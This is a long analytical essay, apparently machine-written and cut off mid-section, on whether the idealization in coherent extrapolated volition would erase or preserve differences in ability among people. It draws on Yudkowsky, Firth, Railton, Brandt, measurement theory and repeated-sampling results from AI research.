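# Whether Idealization Erases or Preserves Differences in Capability Among People

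## The proposal, and why differences in ability matter to it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than human beings. Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what people would want if their knowledge, thinking, character and shared life were improved in specified ways, and it would act where those improved people agreed, rather than follow people's present orders or a list of moral principles from its programmers. This imagined improvement is usually called idealization or extrapolation.

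People now differ in how well they remember, reason and judge. If idealization removed those differences, the improved people would decide as equals, but if it preserved them, the improved people might have reason to hand decisions to the most capable among them.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a character, Fred, who faces two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands him box A does what he said but does not help him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. That wish is his volition, as distinct from his decision to ask for box A. To find Fred's volition, the friend imagines what he would ask for if he knew one more fact.

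In the diamond case, the imagined Fred differs so little from the real one that the idealization is hard to notice. It is more obvious in a harder case from the same essay, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would now need several background disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Even a successful crash course would take years. Telling Fred about the diamond puts him level with anyone else who knows about it, but it is much less clear that years of education would put him level with an engineer who took the same course.

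CEV idealizes everyone in four respects. People would know more, as Fred would know about box B. They would also think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches "faster" to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. People would also be "more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the extrapolation reduces his hatred, and the extrapolated Fred is horrified at the plan. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", so the AI models people living and arguing with one another rather than who each would become alone in a padded cell.

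### Whose wishes, and how they count

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on an online reference site, starts from everyone now alive and gives each person equal weight, expressly including very young children and tribes that have had no contact with the outside world. The reasons are partly moral and partly political. Ignoring living people because they are powerless would be unfair, and they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes. Politically, excluding them might offend their relatives, and "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that strangers can agree on. The dead and other animals are excluded at first, though the extrapolated population could decide to include them.

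Including children makes the initial range of ability about as wide as it could be. It also shows how much the word "improvement" leaves unspecified. Yudkowsky observes that the aim of becoming an adult comes from a six-month-old's genes and parents, not from anything in the infant's own mind. An extrapolation that followed only the infant's psychology might produce a kind of super-infant rather than an adult. Although he does not say so, this implies that an infant and a physicist could end up very far apart if each received more of what they already had.

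Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Muddle and spread weaken a wish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. Spread is the AI's inability to predict what the person would want. Under this scheme, a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Ruling out a narrow danger also takes less agreement than pushing humanity into one particular future.

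Arbital keeps the emphasis on strength of preference, so a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if most other people do not care much either way. Giving weight to strong preferences can also go badly wrong. A 2023 note on the page accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one bargaining scheme, in which negotiations start from a lottery that could make anyone dictator. If one percent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for the rest, they could extract enormous concessions from everyone else, who would want to avoid the lottery.

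The counting rules do not mention ability, but ability may still affect the count indirectly. People who reason poorly will tend to leave more contradictions unresolved, and Yudkowsky says coherence rises when "more settled philosophy" supports a wish. If some people remained better reasoners after idealization, the count could favour them even if no one intended it. This is an inference from his rule; he does not say it himself. Two days after first drafting the document, he also gave the counting rules a smaller role in it. He came to see them as features of a pleasant world to live in, which belonged in the starting procedure only if they did not interfere with revising it.

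### The parts of capability

Capability is how well a person reaches correct answers and good decisions, and a capability gap is the difference between two people's capability. An improvement may close the gap in one part of capability and leave the gap in another unchanged.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is psychologists' standard way of dividing cognitive ability. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) uses broad abilities from the theory, including comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned and can use), fluid reasoning (solving new problems without learned methods), short-term working memory (holding material in mind and manipulating it) and processing speed (doing simple tasks quickly and accurately). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on the same theory to grade machines on ten equally weighted components, including speed.

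How strongly these abilities predict mathematical performance depends on the skill. Niileksela and colleagues estimated the effects by pooling more than 47,000 correlations from the manuals of 122 test batteries. When the other broad abilities are equal, a difference of one standard deviation in processing speed goes with a difference of 0.30 standard deviations in math fluency, which is quick and accurate work with familiar procedures, but only 0.11 in solving realistic problems. For fluid reasoning, the effect is 0.19 on fluency and 0.25 on problem solving. Comprehension-knowledge has a negligible effect on fluency and an effect of 0.23 on problem solving. Making everyone equally quick would therefore seem likely to narrow gaps in routine arithmetic more than gaps in hard problems. That is a guess, because the correlations come from people whose speed differs naturally, and nobody in the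 data had become faster. The abilities are also considerably correlated, so people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

Insight, the moment when somebody sees the three-rope solution, fits the scheme less neatly. Fluid reasoning is probably the closest match, but a person can reason flawlessly while following a bad plan.

Moral judgment needs separate treatment because it does not reliably follow intelligence. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, reviewed research going back to 1941 and found contradictory results. Several studies of gifted adolescents reported better moral reasoning. Beißert and Hasselhorn's study of 129 German children aged six to eight found no relation between intelligence and either moral reasoning or moral motivation. Neither result is strong, because much of the work on gifted students equates giftedness with intelligence,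 and the German study measured little beyond inductive reasoning. A clinical finding in the same review seems more informative. Some patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before 16 months of age grew up with normal language and intelligence but never acquired moral rules.

There is also a conceptual reason to expect some separation. *Procedural Moral Enhancement* points out that skill with numbers has no clear bearing on most moral questions, though logical competence does help, for instance in spotting contradictions among one's own beliefs. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* argues similarly that general cognitive ability only partly explains wise reasoning, the context-sensitive handling of uncertain situations. An idealization that made everyone equally intelligent could therefore leave them unequal in judgment.

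### A fork

If idealization made everyone equally capable, two idealized people might still disagree, but neither would have reason to defer to the other as more likely to be right.

This changes if differences in ability survive idealization. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. On average, they will disagree on 42 questions in a hundred, and the abler person will be right on 36 of those. If the weaker person knows nothing else, they do better to adopt the abler person's answer whenever the two disagree.

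The arithmetic applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as where a diamond is. It does not apply to which pizza topping is best, Arbital's example of a matter on which extrapolated people need not agree. Whether moral questions have right answers is disputed. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, calls CEV "volitional all the way down", because its criterion of correctness is what improved humanity would want. On that reading, one improved person cannot be abler than another by seeing a moral truth that is independent of everybody's wishes, but could still be better at establishing facts, foreseeing consequences and noticing conflicts among aims. The same paper holds that accuracy and competence are "presupposed by the extrapolation operator itself", so CEV needs some notion of better and worse thinking.

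A remaining gap in ability would matter politically because CEV is only a starting procedure. The extrapolated population may replace it with another AI, a legislative procedure, a constitution or even a god, and Yudkowsky wants a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite it entirely. He accepts that this could hurt some of the people included at the start. In his example, a selfish 80 percent votes to disenfranchise a kinder 20 percent, which he calls "a real possibility" and declines to rule out in advance. He is worried there about how nice people are, but a population could use the same power to put its ablest members in charge, even if everyone was included equally at the start.

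### Weighting, persuasion and deference

Able people could gain more influence than others in three ways, only one of which depends on what improved people would choose about authority.

Designers could give some people more weight before the AI runs, either by extrapolating only Nobel laureates or by including everyone and giving laureates ten votes each. Yudkowsky writes that programmers "do not deserve, a priori" a larger vote than anyone else, and he dislikes weighting by wisdom too. Arbital does allow a special role for people who contributed to the project, in proportion to their contribution, but they may only accept or reject the result, not edit it. If the designers' rule for counting agreement accidentally favored clear reasoners, that would also be a form of weighting, since it would come from the designers.

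People in the extrapolation can persuade one another. Suppose one person sees the three-rope solution and explains it, and everyone else comes to prefer it for reasons they can check themselves. That person's idea has prevailed, but all the votes are still equal and nobody has given up their own judgment. It is more troubling if the listeners cannot follow the argument and defer to the speaker because he or she is fluent.

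Deference means adopting another person's judgment in place of one's own because theirs seems more reliable. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, takes its account of deference from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, in which a listener can treat an expert's word either as evidence to weigh with other evidence or as an authority that replaces the listener's own reasoning. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) reports a standing objection to treating an expert's word as an authority, which is that people who do so abandon their own grounds for belief and receive no new ones if the authority gives no reasons.

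One way to tell persuasion from deference is to suppose that the able person turns out to be unreliable. People who understood the three-rope argument can keep their belief because the argument is still sound, while people who deferred have lost their only reason for it. Endorsed deference is deference that improved people would themselves choose. It might distribute power the same way a designer's weighting would, but its justification would be different because the people who gave up influence would have agreed to do so after the improvement.

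### A thin literature

Neither founding text settles whether improved people would remain unequal in ability, and their wording gives some support to each answer. The closest passage in Yudkowsky's essay is a reader's question about whether the best vision might belong to a rare few. Yudkowsky replies mainly by asking who would judge what counts as wise. A comment beneath the Arbital page lists rival ways of assigning weight, none of them based on ability: equally to the living, to every creature with a plausible extrapolation, by present influence, to all humans who have ever lived, or to people who would have existed in future generations.

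An early critique, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), objected that the plan discounted politics, that the extrapolation would probably fail to converge, and that the plan did not explain how an AI would recognize human volition. It did not raise differences in ability between people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes CEV as what the human race would want "if we were more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable". That wording could mean that everyone reaches the same level or that everyone improves from their own starting point. Few sources argue the point directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on real people and on AI models. These experiments are all analogies, because nobody has undergone idealization.

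## A common endpoint or an equal push

Whether idealization closes gaps in ability depends first on whether it brings everyone to the same level or gives everyone the same amount of help. A language school might have one student who has studied Portuguese for ten years and another who has never studied it. Teaching both until they were fluent would close the gap between them, but giving each a hundred hours of lessons probably would not.

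An idealization has a common endpoint if it brings everyone to the same level, whatever their starting point. It is an equal push if it applies the same improvement to everyone from their own starting point. A threshold is an intermediate kind, which brings everyone to at least a minimum level and leaves differences above it unchanged. For example, a language school with a threshold would teach only the students who couldn't yet hold a conversation, and only until they could.

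### Two wordings of one proposal

Under Arbital's wording, people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as the AI, and consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or more ability to modify themselves.

Arbital's version sets a common endpoint for some parts of capability and leaves the others open. For knowledge and speed, the endpoint is the AI's level. If a hunter-gatherer and an engineer both know everything the AI knows and think at its speed, neither knows anything the other doesn't, and neither thinks faster. (This leaves aside whether a human mind could use so much information.) Perfect self-knowledge is also a single level. But self-control only has to be "better", and the wording sets no level for memory, insight or judgment, so two people could consider the same argument and only one of them spot the flaw.

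The 2004 essay has no such outside standard. Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" cover "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", and the result of a transform depends on the process it starts from. Suppose one person habitually looks for exceptions to a rule and another never does. With more neurons, the first would presumably find exceptions faster, while the second would reach unchecked conclusions faster. Yudkowsky does not discuss such a pair, but his wording suggests this result.

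His answer to a reader who asked how the extrapolation would work also suggests an equal push. The AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what would happen if someone upgraded it by inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what their opinions became after fifty years of growing up. Everybody would get the same year and the same fifty years but start with a different mind, so the push is equal, at least for thinking and growing up. Inserted knowledge is harder to classify, because giving two people the same fact makes them equal on that fact but leaves the rest of their knowledge unequal.

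Giving everyone the same number of extra years would not raise everyone's ability equally, though. Fifty years would take an infant through childhood, school and much of a working life, while a fifty-year-old would reach a hundred. The infant would gain far more ability, so even this version would close some of the widest gaps.

The two wordings may be closer than they look. Arbital offers its list only as a rough statement, and later describes three "directions" of extrapolation: increased knowledge, increased consideration of arguments and increased reflectivity. A direction has no built-in endpoint, so perhaps the list describes where people would arrive if they went as far in each direction as the AI had.

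Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page about what the word "right" means, uses a limit of this kind. It describes asking a superintelligence how many grains of sand a person would think were on a beach, in the limit of that person's brain representing everything the superintelligence knew and thinking very quickly. Any two people at that limit should give the same number, because only one number is correct. This works for knowledge because the superintelligence knows a definite amount, and everyone who has learned all of it knows equally much. Judgment and self-control have no obvious maximum, so people who keep receiving equal increases in them may never become equal.

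### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers were idealizing people long before anyone proposed CEV, usually to explain what makes something good or right. Arbital lists the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest antecedents. These older theories differ widely in how much of the original person they keep.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, preserves almost no differences in capability among people. For Firth, calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Two people who became ideal observers would therefore know the same non-moral facts. "Otherwise normal" might allow one to reason better than the other, but with no non-moral facts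 left to work out, it is hard to see what use that advantage would be.

Most of the differences in what they want would also disappear, because an observer without interests or passions no longer favours their own career or children. Some differences of temperament could remain. Firth's definition would then give no verdict wherever the two observers reacted differently, since it depends on how *any* ideal observer would react.

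Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts with a particular person, A. He gives A "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about A's constitution, circumstances and history, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

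Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but already wants clear fluids. Whether through knowledge or luck, Tad's wants fit his interests better than Lonnie's fit his. Idealization would remove this advantage, because "unqualified" powers presumably have no limit and so can't be greater in one person than in another. Their knowledge might still differ, since Railton's definition, read literally, makes Lonnie-Plus a complete expert on Lonnie but leaves open how much he knows about Tad. Each would then have reason to defer to the other about the other's life, but because the deference is mutual, neither would be in charge.

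Railton expressly allows the two to want different things. He says people and their environments differ, so there is no need to assume that everyone has the same basic interests. He also suggests in a footnote that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to become more alike too. If he is right, a common endpoint in knowledge would also make people's desires more alike. But similar desires could easily be producing the similar beliefs instead, since people who choose a career pick up the beliefs that go with it.

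It is less clear whether A+ can give up something that A wanted for its own sake. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that full information and skill at choosing means to an end give A+ no grounds for revising A's ultimate ends. A commenter replied that such a large change in knowledge might alter those ends anyway, and the blogger reported that Railton had said much the same in person. The blogger objected that if learning all the facts about snails somehow made people want to count blades of grass, that would reveal a quirk in human psychology without giving anyone a reason to count grass. On either view, Lonnie-Plus and Tad-Plus could be equally able and still want different things.

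Richard Brandt's 1979 version changes people much less. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with "all available relevant information" (Brandt's phrase, quoted in Velleman 1988), and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Someone who has hated dogs since one bit him at age four would repeatedly picture how most dogs behave and see whether the hatred lasted.

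Brandt's therapy does not make the patient quicker or cleverer. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, it tries to modify idiosyncratic childhood associations by heightening people's awareness and training them to discriminate better among the things they perceive. Two patients with different histories would each shed some errors, but their reasoning would otherwise remain about as far apart as before. They could also still want different things. The chapter objects that Brandt has confused conditioning with deliberation, so his therapy separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones but does little to show which are rational. If that is correct, Brandt's idealization barely affects capability.

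### A minimum level

People with very low abilities pose a problem for both an equal push and a common endpoint. Yudkowsky worries about infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If they were extrapolated purely from their own psychology, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue, at least as most other people would define it. More computing power would do little for someone who could no longer form memories.

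He suggests that humankind might define a range of satisfactory starting minds and require any mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. How this threshold affects the gap between two people depends on where they start. Suppose the lowest satisfactory mind scores 60 on a scale of capability. People at 20 and 50 both rise to 60, so the difference between them disappears. The difference between people who start at 50 and 90 falls from 40 points to 30. People at 70 and 90 stay 20 points apart.

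If the minimum is about the level of an ordinary eighteen-year-old, as the example suggests, most of the differences among adults lie above it. A threshold would keep the infant from becoming a super-infant but would not narrow the gap between an average adult and a brilliant one. It could be combined with an equal push, which would then start from a narrower range of capability.

Yudkowsky says humankind might later decide on the requirement, but he is unsure that it would. A civilization of the thirty-second century might prefer to let super-infants go their own way. But infants are in the extrapolated population from the start, so the AI has to extrapolate them before anyone has chosen a minimum. His partial answer is to rely on the rest of the population, whose wishes about infants also count.

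He describes a different sort of threshold in his account of how CEV might end. He expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people know enough, and are smart, experienced and wise enough, that their decisions no longer clash badly with their volitions. The test compares each person's decisions with their own extrapolated wishes, so two people of very unequal ability could both pass.

### One generic human

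Designers could also avoid the problem of unequal people by extrapolating only one person. Yudkowsky mentions this as a fallback in case extrapolating humanity turned out badly because most people did not care about being better. The programmers might then start from "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push toward altruism.

Starting from a single generic human removes every difference in ability by construction. It also removes the population, so there is nobody to agree with, outvote or defer to. The designer still has to decide how able the generic human is. Taking the average of all living people would give a different starting mind from taking a healthy adult, and nobody's actual abilities or wishes would settle which was right.

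Another of Yudkowsky's fallbacks is an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people, all from the top one percent in niceness. Genetic diversity would presumably bring back differences in ability, since people aren't selected for how well they think. Yudkowsky was wary of all these alternatives. He would have allowed the programmers about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and thought that anyone searching through sixteen options for a good one had already failed.

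### What each choice costs

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay defines a measure, distance, that helps to compare the drawbacks. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and on how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish completely incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, while his views on the code of a safe AI are at least at medium distance.

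A common endpoint set at the AI's level would be far from nearly everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that a person extrapolated far enough might become something too powerful and alien for the present person to understand. He imagines a case in which our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow. That may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but he thinks it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

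But almost everything in such a mind would have come from the AI. What Fred and the engineer knew beforehand would be a tiny part of what they now knew, and their old habits of thought might matter just as little. They would be equals, but largely because the idealization had replaced most of what distinguished them. A defender could answer that learning something new takes nothing away, and that Fred's loves and aversions might survive any amount of information. That is possible, and Railton's theory depends on something like it. But he also warns that giving people the information and capacities they need to find out their real interests may disturb the psychology one hoped to observe.

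*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* gives an example in which the gain in ability itself causes the problem. A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than before, and A would rather die. A+ shares this desire but is now far cleverer than A. Asked what it would want in A's position, A+ would see becoming A as a catastrophic decline and want to die, although A has lost nothing. The post suggests treating the desire as referring to A's own level throughout. A comment beneath the Arbital page addresses a similar problem by limiting the improved self to knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time and resources, so that it would regard the original as misinformed rather than disabled. This would give up the AI's level as the standard for everyone and, if people differ in what they could ever learn, set a separate ceiling for each person.

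An equal push avoids most of this. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as having to climb the mountain of a person's volition from the foothills of their current self. After a year's thought and fifty years of growing up, the result would still be recognizably that person's. The drawback is that people who reason well at the start keep their advantage. They may also get more out of the year of thought than others, which would widen the gap.

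Distance also creates a fairness problem that Yudkowsky does not mention. Fred has to travel much farther than the engineer to reach a common endpoint, and Yudkowsky wanted distance to weaken positive proposals ("do this") much more than warnings. The people who started with the least ability would therefore have the least say over positive proposals, even though idealization had made everyone equally capable. An equal push would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the same conclusion is usually harder to explain to a less able listener. Yudkowsky later demoted his counting rules, which makes this consequence less certain, but any rule that discounts distant wishes would have some such effect.

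### Whether anything selects one definition

Philosophers who explain value by what improved people would want have looked for a single correct definition of idealization, but the obvious candidates all have problems.

Full information looks the most likely to produce a common endpoint, at least for knowledge, because someone who knows every fact has nothing left to learn. It leaves open how fast a person should think, how vividly they should imagine, and how they should settle a conflict between two things they want. It also leaves open the order in which they should learn. Someone who studies the case for monastic life before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who does it the other way round, even if both know everything in the end. Railton hopes to reach A+ by a series of small changes in belief, and he admits that this works only if their order does not matter,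 which he calls a big "if".

The choice could instead depend on how people now wish to be improved. CEV allows for this with the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But one person may want to be as clever as the machine, another may want a year off and a good library, and many would hesitate between the two. Treating those wishes as final would also conflict with the purpose of idealizing people, which was to correct judgments made in ignorance.

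Asking the improved people which improvement they prefer is circular, because someone has to improve them first. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the invented word "flongy", since nobody can ask what definition of it people would choose if they were flongier. He would instead proceed in steps, asking what people would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more and thought faster, then asking those wiser people the same question, and so on. This avoids the circle only because the designers specify the first step themselves. Later approval is weak evidence that the designers chose well, because people raised to the AI's level might endorse that choice, and people given fifty years might think fifty years about right. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions could lead to different stable results, and he would accept any that left people in a good place to live.

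He does offer one rule for choosing how far to go. The AI could extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agreed with one another and did not conflict with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try a different order of evaluation. If that also failed, it should conclude that humankind did not want anything in the relevant sense. The AI would set one distance for the whole population, which again resembles an equal push. But the rule tests for agreement, and people can agree while remaining very unequal in capability. For example, nearly everyone, whatever their ability, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips.

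For the same reason, it would not be enough to show that every sensible definition leads to the same wishes. A population raised to a common endpoint and a population given an equal push could both want cruelty abolished, but only the second might contain people with reason to defer to others. Yudkowsky could leave the definition partly open because he wanted to know only what people would wish for. To find out whether differences in ability survive, we have to stipulate how far each person is idealized and from what starting point.

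## How the measure decides whether a gap has closed

Suppose two students of Portuguese know 100 and 140 words, and a school teaches each of them 1,000 new ones. They now know 1,100 and 1,140. The difference between them is still 40 words, but the ratio has fallen from 1.4 to about 1.04. If the school had instead multiplied both vocabularies by ten, the students would know 1,000 and 1,400 words. The ratio would still be 1.4, but the difference would have grown to 400.

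Both courses give everyone an equal push, which can close a gap on one measure while preserving or widening it on another. Neither course changes rank, which is only a matter of who is ahead. If everyone reaches the same endpoint, such as 1,400 words, the gap disappears on all three measures.

### Why IQ scores do not help

The arithmetic works for vocabulary because a word count has a true zero and equal units, which makes it what the psychologist S. S. Stevens called a ratio scale. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table of scales. The table lists temperature in Celsius as an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. It lists the hardness of minerals as an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. It lists standard scores, which include IQ scores, as an interval scale with a question mark.

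An IQ score of 130 places someone in the top 2 percent of the population, but it does not mean they are 30 percent smarter than the average person. *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (Haier, 2014) makes this point against studies that reported gains in intelligence after a few weeks of mental training. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same gain as a rise from 133 to 136.

The reason is how test makers produce the scores. In one common method, they rank people of the same age by how many questions they answered correctly, then convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* applies this method to a simulated population of 24 million. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, describes a second method, which shifts and stretches the raw scores so that their average is 100 and their standard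 deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15.

Either method would hide what idealization had done. If testers scored the whole improved population afresh, adding 1,000 to everybody's raw score or multiplying it by ten would leave every IQ unchanged. With the ranking method, any other improvement that kept people in the same order would also leave every IQ unchanged, even if it nearly closed the gaps between them or made them enormous.

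Haier thinks that claims of increased intelligence need a ratio scale, and that none yet exists. He cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to use response times in milliseconds. But even with a true ratio scale, whether a gap has closed would depend on how it is measured. Suppose one person needs 400 milliseconds for a simple choice and another needs 600, and idealization doubles everyone's speed. Their times fall to 200 and 300 milliseconds, which halves the difference in time. Their speeds rise from 2.5 and 1.7 choices per second to 5 and 3.3, which doubles the difference in speed. The ratio stays at 1.5 throughout.

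Ordinal scores allow even more freedom. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, imagine a test of three skills that people can learn only in order. Scoring one point per skill assumes that each skill is worth the same. If the skills are reading English, reading Latin and conversing fluently in Latin, most people would value the first far more than the others. In their example, two groups of twenty take the test, and the gap between the group averages is 0.73 standard deviations at one point per skill. Spacing the scores differently, with the same results, can produce a gap anywhere from 0 to 1.20 standard deviations.

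Bond and Lang found the same fragility in real data. On one reading test, the gap between black and white American children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Changing the spacing between test scores, while keeping everyone in the same order, could make this kind of growth vanish or double. As one remedy, they consider tying the scores to an outcome people care about, such as later earnings. For people who must make decisions together, a natural outcome is how often each person gets the right answer.

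### Giving everyone more tries

Someone who thinks faster can make more attempts at a problem in the same time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. AI researchers use the same idea in a measure called pass@k, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the expected share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts.

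If a weaker person has a chance *p* = 0.1 of succeeding on each try and an abler one has *p* = 0.3, the difference in their chances of at least one success is 0.20 with one try. It peaks at about 0.42 with five tries, then falls to 0.12 with twenty and almost nothing with a hundred. An improvement equivalent to a few extra tries would therefore widen the gap, while an extreme improvement would close it.

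As two people get more tries, the difference between their success rates eventually shrinks toward zero, but the ratio of their failure rates keeps growing. With one try, the weaker person fails 1.3 times as often as the abler one. With twenty tries, the weaker person fails about 12 percent of the time and the abler one less than 0.1 percent, a ratio of about 150, and the ratio grows without limit as tries are added. If failure meant a bridge collapsing, many people would consider the ratio the more important measure, at least until both risks became too small to matter.

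If we measure the gap by effort, it never changes. The weaker person always needs about 3.4 times as many tries to reach a given chance of success, so 17 tries do for them roughly what 5 do for the abler person. Some AI models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) plotted success against the logarithm of the number of tries and found that the curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. A sideways shift on this scale means that one model needs a roughly constant multiple of the other's tries to reach the same success rate.

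### Personal ceilings

The formula implies that anyone with some chance of success will eventually succeed if they keep trying. This is false if there are problems the person could never solve. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula overstates how often repeated tries succeed when the chance of success varies from problem to problem. As the number of tries increases, the success rate levels off at the share of problems on which that chance is above zero.

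Suppose the weaker person could ever solve 0.6 of the problems and the abler one 0.9. Their success rates on a single try stay at 0.1 and 0.3 if each try at a problem they are able to solve succeeds with probability one sixth for the weaker person and one third for the abler one.

| Tries | Weaker, no ceiling | Abler, no ceiling | Difference | Weaker, ceiling 0.6 | Abler, ceiling 0.9 | Difference |
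|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With ceilings, the gap settles at 0.3, and more tries don't close it. But up to five tries, the gap is practically the same with and without ceilings. An experiment that gave people a little extra time could therefore find a widening gap without showing whether unlimited time would close it. Whether real people have such ceilings is an empirical question.

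A ranking can also reverse if the person who is slower at first has the higher ceiling. Something like this happens when developers train a language model by rewarding answers that a program can check. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes how the trained model does better than the original on a single try, but the original overtakes it when both get many tries. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any update that raises single-try success overall must lower it on some problems. If those are the hardest problems, which matter most after many tries, the original model ends up ahead. Giving both models the same additional help, in this case more tries, would then change both the size of the gap and its direction.

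### Finding an answer and recognizing it

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave a small AI model, Tmax-9B, and a much stronger one, GLM-5.2, up to 32 independent tries at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8 percent of the time with one try and Tmax-9B 55.1 percent. With 32 tries, the figures were 92.0 and 84.0 percent, so the gap fell from 17.7 points to 8.0. The gap shrank less on the harder set.

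The same figures also show the gap widening when it is measured as a ratio of failure rates. The small model failed 1.65 times as often as the stronger one on one try, and twice as often with 32 tries. Thirty-two tries are too few to tell whether the remaining 8 points reflect a ceiling or would disappear with more attempts.

In these tests a program checked every attempt, so a model got credit for a right answer even if it could not have picked that answer out. Suvarna and colleagues tested this ability separately by giving each model the same 32 attempted solutions per task, all produced by a third model, and asking it to choose one. On the easier set, the stronger model chose a working solution 64.6 percent of the time and the small one 55.4 percent. More attempts had made a right answer easier to find, but on the harder set they also widened the stronger model's lead in choosing one,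 from 3.3 points with 8 candidates to 6.8 with 32.

Without a checker, extra tries can widen the gap in accuracy between two people as far as possible. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question many times and settles on their most frequent answer. One is right on 60 percent of tries and the other on 40 percent. After 101 independent tries, the first person's majority answer is right about 98 percent of the time and the second's about 2 percent. Bay and Yearick describe the same effect in language models. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, further sampling makes the model more likely to settle on that answer.

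Fred can check where the diamond is by opening the box, but people have no equally direct way to check a moral argument or the design of a new constitution. The repeated-tries formula therefore probably overstates how much extra thought would narrow the gaps between people on such questions.

### Ability and difficulty

Repeated tries change the person's opportunities but leave the problem fixed. To vary both ability and difficulty, test theorists often use the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each person has an ability and each problem a difficulty, both on one scale, and the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

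P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits an item response model to the answers AI systems gave on tests in several languages. In this model, a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a one-half chance of answering it correctly.

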